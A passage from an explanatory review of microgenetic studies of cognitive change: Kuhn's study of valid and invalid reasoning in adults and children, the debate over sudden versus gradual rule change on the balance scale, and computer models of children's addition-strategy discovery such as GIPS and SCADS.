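| B | Small | No | Deep | Small | Red | Fifth |
| C | Large | No | Shallow | Small | Red | Second |

Comparing A with B is a controlled comparison because only sail size changed. Both boats went equally far, so it is valid to conclude that sail size makes no difference here. Someone who compares A with C might conclude that large sails make boats faster, as nine of the 15 adults included in the analysis of this problem had believed from the start. That conclusion is invalid because the boat and the depth of the water also changed.

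The researchers counted an inference as valid only if the person cited at least two cases that differed only in the feature in question and drew the right conclusion from them. Inferences from a single case, or from prior belief alone, were invalid. An invalid inference can still reach a true conclusion. A person who compared B with C and said that small boats are faster would be right, even though the depth of the water had also changed.

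### Ten weeks of valid and invalid reasoning

The table gives the average percentage of inferences that were valid, separating claims that a feature matters from claims that it makes no difference.

| Claim and problem | Adults, weeks 1–5 | Adults, weeks 6–10 | Children, weeks 1–5 | Children, weeks 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matters, physical | 43 | 63 | 18 | 22 |
| Matters, social | 27 | 50 | 10 | 11 |
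| No difference, physical | 76 | 79 | 23 | 42 |
| No difference, social | 72 | 90 | 21 | 34 |

Both groups improved, but the adults improved mainly by making fewer invalid inferences. Between the first five weeks and the last five, the average adult made about six fewer invalid claims that a feature matters in the physical problems and about eleven fewer in the social ones, while valid claims of this kind rose by only one or two.

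Most adults used both valid and invalid reasoning for most of the ten weeks, much as strategies coexist in Siegler's overlapping waves model. Ten of the 17 made at least one valid inference in their first session, and 16 had done so by the fifth week. But in the last part of the study, 11 of the 15 who remained still made invalid inferences about the physical problems, and 10 did about the social ones.

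Kuhn and colleagues concluded that abandoning an old strategy seems to be harder than acquiring a new one, which reverses the usual picture of development. They have strong evidence that old strategies are hard to abandon, because their records show how long a poor strategy can persist alongside a good one. The evidence that new strategies are easier to acquire is weaker. Many of the adults could already make controlled comparisons when the study began, so the records don't show how hard that strategy had been to find.

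The children's records suggest that discovering how to run a fair experiment can be hard too. Five of the 15 children made no valid inference in the first five weeks, and six made only one. Even a single valid inference could be luck. Suppose a child deliberately changes the sail size on every run but picks the other four features at random. All four will stay the same on one run in 24, on average. Over 22 runs, about the number the children made on each problem, there is a 60% chance of this happening at least once. The child would still have to notice the comparison and draw the right conclusion, but could do so without understanding why the other features should stay the same.

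Only a few children clearly went from making almost no valid inferences to making them regularly. One of them, Norman (the names are pseudonyms), had been making invalid inferences for eight weeks. In the ninth, he correctly predicted how far a car would go, complained that he had learned nothing new and said, "I want to do an experiment." He then ran two cars that differed only in colour and concluded that colour made no difference. He started making controlled comparisons in the social problem a few days later.

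Norman's change did not follow a failure. Across the children, the first valid inference was as likely to follow a result that fitted the child's beliefs as one that contradicted them. Similarly, several first uses of the min strategy came on problems that children could already solve.

### How a wrong belief survives good evidence

The case of an adult called Carmen shows that someone can know a sound strategy and still not use it where it matters. She believed that funny television programmes were more popular than serious ones, but humour had no effect in the records the researchers had made up. In her first session, she looked at two programmes that differed only in humour and had the same rating, and said that children were just as interested in serious programmes. When the interviewer asked directly whether humour made a difference, she said it did, citing an earlier programme that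 was funny and had a better rating but was also shorter and had commercials.

By the fifth session, Carmen was testing the day of the week, the commercials and the length of the programme one at a time, but when she tested humour, she changed three features at once. A week earlier she had claimed that funny programmes with music always got an excellent rating. She had seen nine such programmes by then, and three had been rated only good. The six excellent ones were all half an hour long, and length did affect the ratings.

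Kuhn and colleagues attribute lapses like this mainly to weak "metastrategic" competence, which is understanding when and why a strategy works rather than being able to carry it out. People who lack this understanding can make controlled comparisons without seeing that other comparisons are unreliable. This explains why adults in general mixed the two kinds of reasoning, but it explains less well why Carmen was careful about the day of the week and careless about humour. Her attachment to the belief probably mattered at least as much, and Kuhn and colleagues agree that such attachments play a part.

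This study also did little to discourage invalid reasoning. Nobody told people that an inference was unsound, and unsound inferences often led to true conclusions. When adults claimed that a feature mattered based on a general impression of all the cases they had seen, they were right 64% of the time in the physical problems and 42% of the time in the social ones. Adults also became fairly good at predicting outcomes. By the last part of their work on each problem, their predictions were off by an average of between a third and just over half of a step on a four-step scale. Similarly, counting-all still earned children gold stars after they had discovered the min strategy.

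Beliefs about people were especially hard to shift. In the first five weeks, 15 of the 17 adults gave up a mistaken belief that some feature mattered in the physical problem, but only four did so in the social problem. The researchers suggest that people know more about schools and television than about boats and cars, and care more about their opinions on those social topics.

There are two other possible reasons for the difference. Sheldon White suggested one in a commentary published with the monograph. He pointed out that people could watch a boat move or a car cross the screen, but had to imagine the pupils and viewers behind a set of records, and he found the social problems "opaque" himself. The second is that the researchers invented the effects. An adult who refused to accept that noise makes no difference in a classroom may well have been right about real classrooms. The interviewers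 made clear that they were asking only about the records in front of them, but it is hard for people to set aside a belief they have good reason to hold.

### What the adults did better

Children explored the problems about as thoroughly as adults did. Both groups looked at roughly a third of the 48 possible combinations of features in each problem, and both became more focused on one feature at a time. They differed mainly in how they used the results. By the end, adults based at least 90% of their inferences on two or more cases, but children did so only about half the time.

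Children also relied more than adults on what they already believed. In the social problems, about 70% of children's invalid claims that a feature mattered did not mention the evidence, even after the interviewer had asked about it. Across both types of problem, the same was true of 10% of such claims by adults in the first five weeks and 3% in the last five.

When children did refer to the evidence, they sometimes remembered it wrongly. A girl called Maria was sure that pupils learn more in quiet classrooms. After seeing sixteen records, she said that noisy classrooms had got poor results, but all three poor results she had seen came from quiet ones.

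Kuhn and colleagues take the adults' greater progress as evidence that the ability to change does not decline after some critical age. This bears on an open question in *Microgenetic Study of Change*, whether people can change in this way only during particular periods of development. The adults' results also cast doubt on the idea that using several strategies at once is a sign of being about to learn, as researchers have suggested for gesture-speech mismatches. Most adults were still mixing strategies in the second half of the study, when their progress had slowed.

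The comparison provides weaker evidence about why the adults improved more. White noted that the researchers could not be sure they had recruited the two groups in the same way, and that they had interviewed about half of the adults in Spanish but all of the children in English. The researchers expected the first kind of criticism and replied in the monograph that starting levels differed much less between the groups than within them. That is true of the averages, and one child, Arnie, reasoned validly throughout, which no adult did. But more than half of the adults made a valid inference in their first session, while most of the children made at most one in five weeks. Most adults were practising a strategy they already had, while most children still had to discover it, so the two groups were probably going through different kinds of change.

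### New problems in the sixth week

The switch to new problems in the sixth week tested whether people had learned something general or only something about particular topics, such as boats and schools. The adults' share of valid inferences did not fall after the switch and rose slightly further in the following weeks. Half of the people had worked on the same problems in the opposite order, so the new problems were not simply easier.

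The children's averages did not fall either, but this is weak evidence because only five children made valid inferences often enough for a fall to be noticeable. Arnie carried on as before. Three others either kept their modest progress in at least one type of problem or made most of their progress after the switch. The fifth, Pedro, seemed to start again with each new problem, making very few valid inferences early in each half of the study and more towards the end.

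The adults' result is notable because psychologists have often found that people fail to apply a new skill to unfamiliar material. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that working on two unrelated problems at once and choosing what to test both helped. An earlier experiment by Kuhn and Ho (1980) gives some support to the second suggestion. Preadolescents who saw the cases another child had chosen also improved over several weeks, but less than the children who did the choosing. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether working on two problems at once was necessary.

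The four problems were also more alike than their topics suggest. Each had five features with the same pattern of effects, and the interviewer asked the same questions every time. White wondered whether people had thought about what the researchers wanted, as a skilled student does with the writer of a multiple-choice test, and wished that someone had asked them. Anyone who had worked out what kind of answer satisfied the interviewer could have used that knowledge on every problem. So it is unclear whether the adults would have reasoned any better about a new topic outside the interviews, where nobody would have asked them how they knew.

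## Balance-scale problems and the evidence for a real jump

The adults in Kuhn's study used valid and invalid reasoning side by side for ten weeks. By contrast, some psychologists have argued that on balance-scale problems, a child who is ready for a better strategy moves to it in a single jump. A trial-by-trial record can show that a change was quick, but it is harder to show that the child passed through nothing in between. The balance scale is useful for studying this question because researchers on both sides have stated their predictions and compared them with the same children's answers.

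### Four rules

The scale is a beam with pegs at equal distances on each side of its centre. The experimenter puts identical weights on one peg on each side, holds the beam still, and asks which side would go down if it were released. The answer depends on the torque on each side, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the centre, so three weights on the second peg balance two weights on the third.

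Siegler concluded in 1976 that children answer by one of four rules, his term for strategies on this task.

| Problem (left; right) | Rule I: compare weights only | Rule II: compare weights; if equal, compare distances | Rule III: consider both, with no method when they conflict | Rule IV: compare torques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weights on peg 2; 3 on peg 4 | Balance | Right | Right | Right |
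| 3 weights on peg 1; 2 on peg 4 | Left | Left | Guess | Right |
| 4 weights on peg 2; 2 on peg 3 | Left | Left | Guess | Left |

No single problem separates all four rules, because Rule II differs from Rule I only when the weights are equal, and Rules II, III and IV then agree. The first problem in the table, a distance problem, shows whether a child has gone beyond Rule I. The second separates Rules III and IV from Rules I and II and from each other. On the third, children who use Rule I or II always give the right answer, while those who use Rule III, which considers distance even when the weights differ, may get it wrong.

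Few people reach Rule IV unaided. In *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007) note that multiplying weight by distance appears difficult to discover. In *Learning to Understand the Balance Beam*, Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well (1986) trained 22 university students who did not know this rule. The argument about jumps mostly concerns the much earlier change from Rule I to Rule II.

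### Signs of a system with two stable states

If you stand a thin plastic ruler on end and press down on the top, it bows to one side. If you then slowly push its middle towards the other side, it hardly moves at first, then snaps across. To make it snap back, you have to push it back some way past the point where it first snapped. Catastrophe theory is the mathematics of systems like this, in which a small, gradual change in a cause can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

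Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the Phase transition from rule I to rule II*, argued that continuous and discontinuous development are hard to tell apart without a formal model of the discontinuous kind. They used the cusp model from catastrophe theory, in which one behaviour depends on two causes. The behaviour was how many distance problems a child got right. The causes were how well the child could take in the difference between the two distances, and how many weights were on the scale. If Rules I and II are two stable states, like the two positions of the ruler, several signs should appear:

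- **Two clusters:** Most children score as Rule I or Rule II predicts, with few in between.
- **Sudden jump:** As the difference in distance grows from problem to problem, a child switches from wrong to right answers and does not switch back.
- **Hysteresis:** A child switches back when the difference shrinks again, but only at a smaller difference than the one that caused the first switch.
- **Divergence:** The two clusters are more distinct when there are more weights on the scale.

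Jansen and van der Maas gave 314 children aged 6 to 10 a paper-and-pencil test with no feedback. The central part had nine distance problems, in which the difference in distance rose from one peg to five and fell back to one. The table sorts the children by their answers. Its counts are calculated from the percentages reported for the same data in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition* (Schapiro and McClelland, 2009).

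| Pattern over the nine problems | Children |
|---|---|
| "Balance" every time (Rule I) | 100 |
| The farther side every time (Rule II) | 102 |
| Sudden jump | 26 |
| Hysteresis | 7 |
| Switched back at the same difference | 11 |
| None of these | 50 |
| Missing answers | 18 |

Children also solved a short set of problems before and after these nine, to test whether their scores formed clusters. Children using Rule I should get one of the five scored problems right, and those using Rule II should get four. On the first set, 52% of the children scored one and 24% scored four, while only 13% scored two or three. Divergence did not appear, but the other signs did. Jansen and van der Maas regarded hysteresis as sufficient evidence that the change was discontinuous.

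### How strong the signs are

Careless mistakes make these counts hard to interpret. If children using Rule II slip on 8% of problems, scores of three would be about a third as common as scores of four, which almost exactly matches the results for the first set of problems. So the children in between may not have been in an intermediate state, and the gap between the clusters could be real.

The same slips make the sudden jumps less impressive. Half of the 26 children who jumped switched at a difference of two, so they got the first problem wrong and the other eight right. At an 8% error rate, about nine children using Rule II would do this by chance. Jansen and van der Maas also gave the children nine problems in which the difference in distance stayed the same and only the shade of the weights changed. Nine children also jumped suddenly on these problems, although the change in shade gave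 them no reason to.

Seven cases of hysteresis are also very few. A child whose attention to distance wavers at random should switch back too early about as often as too late. Any children who switched back too early would be among the 50 whose answers fitted none of the patterns. Without a count of those children to compare with the seven, the hysteresis is weak evidence of two stable states.

The best evidence for a real jump comes from 11 children who switched at a difference of four or five pegs. They had said "balance" on three or four problems in a row, then got every remaining problem right, including the small-difference problems they had missed a minute or so earlier. Careless mistakes would rarely produce this pattern. A child who was just more sensitive to large differences than to small ones should have gone back to "balance" as the difference shrank.

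*The development of children's rule use on the balance scale task*, a later study by the same researchers, covered 905 people aged 5 to 19 and found both consistent and inconsistent rule use. Jansen and van der Maas (2002) proposed a restricted version of Siegler's overlapping waves. According to Schapiro and McClelland, Jansen and van der Maas concluded that only the change from Rule I to Rule II and the change to Rule IV met their conditions for discontinuous rule use. So even the main advocates of jumps did not claim that they occur throughout development.

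### Sixteen trials with feedback

The children in the 2001 study had at most nine problems in which to change their approach, and nobody told them whether they were right. Siegler and Chen (1998) gave children feedback and followed them trial by trial. According to *The Effect of Feedback and Operational Experience on Children's Rule Learning* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2017), the 1998 study tested four- and five-year-olds on distance problems, with 16 feedback trials between a pretest and a posttest. On each trial, the child predicted what the scale would do, watched it move, and explained the result.

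On average, the children improved gradually on distance problems over the trials, but an average can hide sudden jumps by individual children. The training also used only one type of problem, so a child could have succeeded by always choosing the farther side, much as some children may have solved inversion problems by repeating the first number.

Li and colleagues' review describes a 1976 study in which Siegler gave feedback to five- and eight-year-olds who all used Rule I. The eight-year-olds were more likely to form a more advanced rule, while the five-year-olds improved on distance problems only after intensive training on them. Siegler, and later Siegler and Chen, suggested that young children fail to move on from Rule I because they have trouble taking in how far the weights are from the fulcrum. If so, children have to notice where the weights are before feedback can teach them that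 position matters.

Li and colleagues tested this idea with 87 children who were five years old on average. Each child got 25 problems of five types in random order, including five distance problems. Some children copied each arrangement onto a second scale before predicting, which forced them to pay attention to the pegs.

| Group | Distance problems right (of 5) | Conflict-weight problems right (of 5) |
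|---|---|---|
| Neither copying nor feedback | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Copying only | 1.45 | 3.36 |
| Feedback only | 2.45 | 3.50 |
| Copying and feedback | 4.35 | 3.05 |

Copying alone made no reliable difference to how children did on the distance problems, and they did not improve from one problem to the next. Children who got feedback did improve, and those who also copied the arrangements improved most. Noticing the distances therefore seems to help mainly when children can also find out how distance affects the scale. This resembles the experiment on equations in which drawing attention to the equals sign unsettled children's strategies without giving them a correct one. However, the children who copied and got feedback also released the scale themselves, so part of their advantage may have come from being more involved.

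The same group did worse than the first on conflict-weight problems, where the side with more weights goes down even though its weights are closer to the centre. Siegler's rules predict that children who learn about distance will do worse on these problems. The experiment can't show how suddenly any one child learned, because five distance problems are too few to distinguish a jump from a quick improvement.

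### A network that learns in small steps

James McClelland, a psychologist at Stanford, has long argued that the apparent jumps can come from gradual learning. In 1989 he built a connectionist model of the balance scale, a network of simple units that learns by slightly adjusting the strengths of its connections after each problem. Twenty input units represented the number of weights on each side and which peg they were on, both from one to five. Four hidden units processed weight and distance separately, and two output units stood for the left and right sides going down. If neither output was clearly stronger, the network's answer was "balance".

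The network trained on all 625 possible problems with one pile of weights on each side, plus nine extra copies of every problem in which the distances were equal. The copies made weight matter more than distance early in training, which is largely why the network first used something like Rule I. Schapiro and McClelland admit that it is unclear whether children rely on weight for the same reason. Distance may be harder for children to grasp because it depends on the positions of both the weights and the centre.

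When Schapiro and McClelland gave this network the 2001 test, its scores clustered at one and four, as the children's had, although it contained no rules and its connections had changed only a little at a time. But it showed no sudden jumps or hysteresis, because its connections did not change during the test. Schapiro and McClelland therefore added random noise and gave the network adjustable levels of attention to weight and to distance. After each answer, these levels changed to make that answer more definite. For example, if the outputs were 0.83 for left and 0.21 for right, the adjustment moved them towards 1 and 0.

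| | Children | Extended network |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | 8.3% | 5.2% |
| Sudden jump at a difference of four | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hysteresis | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Switched back at the same difference | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Landed on a score of two or three after improving from one | 57% | 89% |

The first four rows are shares of all 314 children and all 1,680 test sessions of the network. Schapiro and McClelland concluded that the signs from catastrophe theory do not prove a discontinuity, and that the change from Rule I to Rule II is typically continuous.

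Their first conclusion is convincing, because a system that nobody would describe as choosing between rules produced hysteresis about as often as the children did. The second is less well supported. Five children made a sudden jump at a difference of four. At that rate the network should have made about 27 such jumps, but it made none. It could not be tested at a difference of five. Of the 54 children who improved from a score of one, 20 went straight to the score that Rule II predicts, compared with 7 of the 65 network sessions that improved. Adding more noise did not close this gap. The children's figure may be too low, since some who scored three may have been using Rule II and made one mistake. Schapiro and McClelland accept that some children may have used explicit rules, and this seems the most likely explanation for the large jumps.

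The extended network is also an ambiguous example of continuous change, because it adjusts attention to make each answer more definite. That process reinforces itself, which can give a system two stable states. The cusp model, meanwhile, assumes that the underlying causes change gradually. Both sides can therefore agree that something changes in small steps, but they disagree about whether children spend time at intermediate levels of sensitivity to distance.

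Other evidence suggests that at least some do. Children are more likely to give the answer a more advanced rule predicts when the difference between the two torques is larger, although Jansen and van der Maas have argued that this happens only when the difference is extreme. When Wilkening and Anderson let children give graded answers instead of choosing among three, a weighted combination of weight and distance fitted their answers better than a set of rules like Siegler's did.

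Two studies on the other side have not settled the matter. Jansen and van der Maas (1997), in *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis*, used a method that sorts people into a few groups by their patterns of answers. It fitted the answers of 484 seventh and eighth graders but not those of McClelland's original network. Schapiro and McClelland object that the method assumes separate groups from the start and that its results depend on constraints the researcher chooses. Van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas (2003), in *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task*, built a rule-based program in which using distance once makes it easier to use again. The program can produce sudden jumps, hysteresis, or a switch back at the same point, depending on the size of this effect, so researchers can't use hysteresis to distinguish a rule-based model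 from a connectionist one.

### The mathematics of a long wait and a quick rise

McClelland's network shows by simulation that small steps can look like stages. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived an exact result for a simpler network, which learns what things are like, for example that canaries can fly. It is linear, meaning that each layer only multiplies its input by connection strengths and adds up the results. With one layer of connections between input and output, learning is fastest at the start and then slows. With two layers, it follows an S-shaped curve:

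a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

Here a(t) is how much of one distinction, such as animals versus plants, the network has learned at time t. It starts at a₀ and ends at s, which measures how strongly the distinction shows in the training examples. The constant τ is larger when the network learns more slowly.

The formula describes a quantity a that grows at the rate 2a(s − a)/τ. Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow again near the end because little is left to learn. A small start slows learning because the network's output depends on the product of its two layers. While both layers' connections are tiny, changing either one barely affects the error, so both learn slowly. As each layer grows, it speeds up the other's learning.

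The next table applies the formula with s and τ both equal to 1.

| Starting value a₀ | Time to reach 10% of s | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| One thousandth | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| One millionth | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| One trillionth | 12.7 | 2.2 |

A smaller starting value makes the wait longer but doesn't change how long the rise takes. Saxe and colleagues say that the transition can be "arbitrarily sharp", which is true relative to the wait. As the starting value shrinks, the rise looks more like a vertical step on a graph of the whole of training, although the network still passes through every value on the way up. With these numbers, a doubles about every 0.35 units of time from the start, so during the wait it grows a hundredfold, from one thousandth to one tenth, while the curve still looks almost flat.

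The network learns a distinction sooner when it shows more strongly in the examples. If the strength s is three times as large, learning takes roughly a third of the time. A network with only one layer learns all the distinctions at about the same time. The effect of strength may explain why McClelland's network should learn weight before distance, since it saw many more problems in which only weight differed.

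The exact result assumes small starting connections, slow learning and nearly uncorrelated inputs. A six-year-old doesn't start from almost no knowledge, and the balance scale requires a multiplication that a linear network can't perform. The formula therefore shows that gradual learning can produce stages without a special mechanism for jumps, but it doesn't show that children's stages arise this way.

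### Telling a jump from a fast change

A steep learning curve is poor evidence of a real jump, because a continuous process can produce an arbitrarily steep curve. Measuring more often is a better way to tell the two apart. If learning follows a continuous S-shaped curve, ten times as many measurements will put ten times as many points on the rise, but if the system jumps between two states, no points will fall between them however often researchers measure. Graded answers would make intermediate states easier to detect, because a child who says "balance" may still think that one side would go down a little.

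Another test is to repeat the nine distance problems a day later. In Schapiro and McClelland's network, attention returns to its usual level at the start of each session, so a jump during one test should largely disappear by the next. A child who had moved to a second stable state would be less likely to go back. The result would not be decisive, because children can also forget a strategy. Most of the children who had found the inversion shortcut seemed to forget it within a week.

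Systems also tend to become unstable before they jump. Zanone and Kelso (1992), in *Evolution of Behavioral Attractors With Learning*, found this in people learning a new pattern of coordinated movement. Their coordination became measurably less stable when it changed qualitatively, and whether they learned abruptly or gradually depended on how the new pattern related to their existing tendencies. A similar loss of stability on the balance scale could look like the hesitation before children first use the min strategy, although a gradual change might make them hesitate too.

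Seeing which answers waver together would be more informative. A child between two stable states should sometimes get both small and large differences in distance wrong, and at other times get both right. If sensitivity to distance grows gradually, the child should waver mainly on differences of one size, get larger ones right consistently, and say "balance" on smaller ones. Nine problems are too few to tell these patterns apart, but several sessions a week, on the schedule Siegler and Jenkins used for addition, would provide enough. Lancaster University's glossary entry on the *Microgenetic method* mentions applying the signs from catastrophe theory to such trial-by-trial records. The balance-scale problems would have to come in a mixed order, since a steadily rising difference may itself teach children to attend to distance.

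## Computer programs that discover the same strategies

Researchers can find the trial on which a child first uses the min strategy, but they can't see what changed in the child's thinking beforehand. They can inspect every change in a computer program that solves the same problems. If the program starts with counting-all and ends with the min strategy, its internal changes are enough to produce this development. Children may still change in a different way, because very different programs can arrive at the same strategies. These programs are therefore most useful when they predict something researchers can look for in children.

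McClelland's network for the balance scale contained only connections, not strategies. Most of the addition programs contain explicit steps, such as raising a finger or saying the next number, so researchers can compare them closely with what children do.

### A program that removes wasted steps

Neches (1981) described HPM, an early program that rewrote its own procedure for adding. It kept a record of its actions, ordered both by time and by the goal each action served. Rules for spotting patterns in this record then produced new steps that replaced or bypassed the old ones. One rule removed parts of the procedure whose results nothing else used. This rule and two others were enough to turn counting-all into the min strategy.

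On the way, however, HPM always passes through two intermediate strategies. Siegler and Jenkins looked for both in their recordings. They saw one of them, counting-on from the first addend, in only one child, who had already found the min strategy, and they never saw the other. A child might pass through an intermediate strategy too quickly for anyone to see it, but it is unlikely that all seven discoverers did.

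HPM also needs a very detailed memory of its own actions. Neches asked how this fits with people's limited ability to report what they have done. Some children in Siegler and Jenkins's study denied using a strategy they had used moments earlier, although a child might have a record of the steps without being able to describe it.

### How GIPS gets from counting-all to the min strategy

Jones and VanLehn wanted a program that needed less memory and went through only the intermediate strategies children had shown. Their program, GIPS (General Inductive Problem Solver), has 16 operators for addition that each carry out one step, such as ending the count of a hand or announcing the answer.

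Every operator has a list of preconditions. Normally, if one of these does not hold, GIPS makes it a subgoal and works on it first. But GIPS also estimates the odds that the operator would work right away. It starts from a base value, then multiplies it by one number for each relevant fact that is true and by another for each that is false. If the odds are above 1, GIPS tries the operator even if some preconditions do not hold.

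Suppose the base odds for ending the count of the left hand are 0.5. The right number of fingers is up, which multiplies the odds by 3, but the count has not reached the right number yet, which multiplies them by 0.5. The result is 0.75, which is below 1, so GIPS keeps counting. With practice, the first multiplier slowly rises from 3, and once it passes 4, the result exceeds 1 and GIPS stops counting early. In this invented example, a slow adjustment produces no visible change for a long time and then a new action on a single trial.

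Most of the strategy changes come from changes to the operator that ends the left hand's count. Three of its preconditions stay the same throughout: GIPS must be raising fingers on that hand, it must be counting that hand, and the hand must stand for one of the addends. The table shows the preconditions that do change and what a listener would hear as GIPS solves 2 + 3.

| Strategy | Other preconditions for ending the left hand's count | Heard for 2 + 3 |
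|---|---|---|
| Counting-all, at first | The count equals the addend | "1, 2"; "1, 2, 3"; "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" |
| Counting-all, after practice | The count equals the addend, and so does the number of raised fingers | The same |
| Shortcut sum | The number of raised fingers equals the addend | "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" |
| Min strategy | None | "3 … 4, 5" |

GIPS counts out two fingers on the left hand. It then resets the count to zero for the right hand, which also marks the left hand as uncounted. After it counts out three fingers on the right, it resets the count again, and the right hand is marked as uncounted too. GIPS can't give an answer while the hands are marked as uncounted, so it counts all five fingers again.

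As GIPS solves more problems, the number of raised fingers always matches the count when this operator works, so GIPS adds the number of raised fingers to the operator's preconditions. This doesn't change its behaviour. Later, GIPS tries ending the count as soon as the second finger goes up, before the count has reached "2". This works, so it deletes the precondition about the count. GIPS then no longer resets the count after the left hand and carries on with "3, 4, 5" on the right. Neither hand is marked as uncounted, so it doesn't count the fingers again, and the result is the shortcut sum.

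To simulate children's errors with the shortcut sum, Jones and VanLehn made GIPS fail on some of the trials with the larger addend on the right, where the mismatch between words and fingers lasts longer. GIPS learned to put the larger addend on the left, and now counted "1, 2, 3" on the left hand and "4, 5" on the right. Then it tried ending the left hand's count before raising any fingers. This worked, so it deleted the precondition about fingers and began at "3". The same change failed with the right hand.

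The three changes that separate counting-all from the min strategy therefore have different causes in GIPS:

- **Naming an addend instead of counting it out:** GIPS learns which facts go along with success, and drops a precondition when an early attempt works without it.
- **Starting with the larger addend:** GIPS makes more mistakes when the larger addend is on the right, and so comes to prefer the other order.
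- **Counting the second addend and the total in one run:** GIPS has a habit of counting whenever it raises a finger, even if it doesn't need the count at that moment.

These changes are independent, so GIPS can learn to name an addend before it learns to start with the larger one, in which case it counts on from the first addend. Jones and VanLehn regard it as a success that GIPS produces all the intermediate strategies seen in children and no others. But GIPS would normally count on from the first addend before it finds the min strategy, whereas the one child who counted this way did so afterwards. GIPS still matches the children better than HPM does, because it can also skip counting on from the first addend, as the other children seem to have done.

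Jones and VanLehn (1994), in *Acquisition of Children's Addition Strategies*, argued that counting-all and the min strategy differ so intricately in structure that standard learning programs could hardly get from one to the other. GIPS avoids much of this difficulty by adjusting when individual steps happen, which produces the new strategy without redesigning the whole procedure.

### What GIPS leaves out

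Jones and VanLehn set up GIPS to begin with counting-all, as the children did. To save time, they also gave it the habit of counting every raised finger. They say GIPS could have learned this habit. But the shortcut sum strategy depends on it, so GIPS didn't discover the whole strategy on its own.

A more serious difference is the feedback. After each early attempt at a step, the user tells GIPS whether it can still solve the problem, whereas the children learned only whether their final answer was right. A child who tried two shortcuts on one problem and got it wrong would not know which shortcut caused the error. GIPS shows that a learner can avoid faulty strategies without understanding addition, but only with much more precise feedback than the children had.

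Jones and VanLehn did not try to reproduce how slowly the min strategy spread after its discovery, because that would have required adding memory-based strategies to GIPS. Challenge problems such as 2 + 23 sped up the spread in children, and Jones and VanLehn expected the same in GIPS, but they argued this from the program's design and did not test it. GIPS also can't distinguish a strategy it can explain from one it can't, so it can't account for why the children who seemed aware of the min strategy used it so much more. Jones and VanLehn suggested adding a second program that would try to explain the steps GIPS had just taken.

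### Practice that frees attention

Siegler and his colleagues first modelled how children choose among strategies they already have. Their 1995 program, the Adaptive Strategy Choice Model (ASCM), records how fast and accurate each strategy has been on all problems, on problems with certain features, and on each particular problem. It also associates answers with problems, so it gradually recalls more sums and counts less. ASCM becomes faster, more accurate and better at matching strategies to problems, but it never finds a new strategy.

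Crowley, Schrager and Siegler (1997), in *Strategy Discovery as a Competitive Negotiation between Metacognitive and Associative Mechanisms*, argued that neither associations nor reasoning about one's own strategies could account for the children's behaviour alone. Children vary a great deal in the strategies they use, but they stay within limits that rule out faulty ones. SCADS, the program that Shrager and Siegler published in 1998, therefore added three components to ASCM:

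- **Attention:** While a strategy is new, SCADS uses its attention to carry out the steps correctly. As practice makes the steps automatic, attention becomes available for looking for improvements.
- **Two rules for changing strategies:** These rules examine the steps that SCADS took on the problem it has just solved. If a sequence of steps is redundant, SCADS deletes one copy. If a strategy works better in one order, such as starting from the larger addend, SCADS creates a version that always uses that order.
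- **A goal sketch:** This is a basic understanding of what addition has to achieve. It works as a filter that rejects any proposed strategy that doesn't represent both addends and include both in the total.

The filter is necessary because the rules also produce bad strategies, such as counting the first addend twice. SCADS rejects these without trying them. It also needs less memory than HPM because it examines only the last problem.

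In *SCADS*, Shrager and Siegler list eight similarities between the program and children. The program uses several strategies over long periods, chooses sensibly among them, and discovers the same strategies as children in the same order. It discovers them without trial and error and without failing first. It applies a new strategy narrowly at first, and more widely after challenging problems.

According to the account of attention, children can discover the min strategy on a problem as easy as 3 + 1 because easy problems leave more attention free than hard ones do. The account explains less well why children slowed down just before the discovery, and this slowdown is not among the eight similarities.

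The researchers included the goal sketch because children had not adopted faulty strategies, so the program's lack of trial and error is not independent evidence for it. The spread of the new strategy after challenging problems is stronger evidence, because it results from the program's general way of choosing strategies, not from a rule about large numbers.

### Interrupting a calculation

SCADS* extends SCADS to problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. It starts out able to add and subtract, and it can immediately give zero for a number minus itself. Its attention always begins at the left, so at first it adds 18 and 5 and then subtracts 5.

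With practice, adding takes up less attention, and SCADS* can interrupt itself and choose a different strategy. On 18 + 5 − 5, this first happens late, when the program has reached 23 and turns to the last number. It then detects that 5 − 5 is zero and answers 18, which an observer would call negation. Each such success primes the program to attend to the right-hand side of the next problem, and this effect gradually spreads to the left. The interruptions come earlier, first during the addition and then before it begins. At that point the program compares the last two numbers first and uses the shortcut from the start.

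Siegler writes that building the program changed his view of how many strategies the children had. He and Stern had identified five from the children's behaviour, but SCADS* produces all five patterns with only two, calculating and the shortcut. The other three are calculations that the shortcut interrupts at different points, or a shortcut that the program can't yet report. Researchers who count strategies from behaviour may therefore split one procedure into two categories, or mistake a gradual shift in timing for a series of new strategies.

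SCADS* can report a strategy only when the number of times it has used the strategy, multiplied by the strategy's average solution time, passes a threshold. If the threshold were 10 seconds, the program could report calculation, which takes about 12 seconds, after one use. The shortcut takes 2.7 seconds, so the program could report it only after the fourth use, which is close to the delay seen in children.

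Unchanged, the rule fits the addition study less well. Some children in that study could describe the min strategy at once and others could not, although the strategy presumably took both groups about the same time. Children's thresholds would have to differ a great deal to explain this.

SCADS* also partly forgets between sessions. Its memories of how well each strategy works become less distinct, so it starts the next session by calculating. Because it keeps some of what it gained, it returns to the shortcut sooner each week, as the children did.

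### Sudden in behaviour, gradual in mechanism

Siegler and Araya ran SCADS* 50 times on the problems from the children's experiment. They varied several of its settings at random so each run could represent a different child. The table compares the results with the children's.

| | Children | SCADS* |
|---|---|---|
| Discovered the shortcut and could report it | Almost all | 100% of runs |
| Used the shortcut without reporting it at some point | Almost all | 81% of runs |
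| Reported the shortcut without any earlier unreported use | Just over 10% | 30% of runs |
| Unreported use on the three trials before the first report | 80% of trials (blocked group) | 60% of trials |
| Unreported use in the whole experiment | 9% of trials | 7% of trials |

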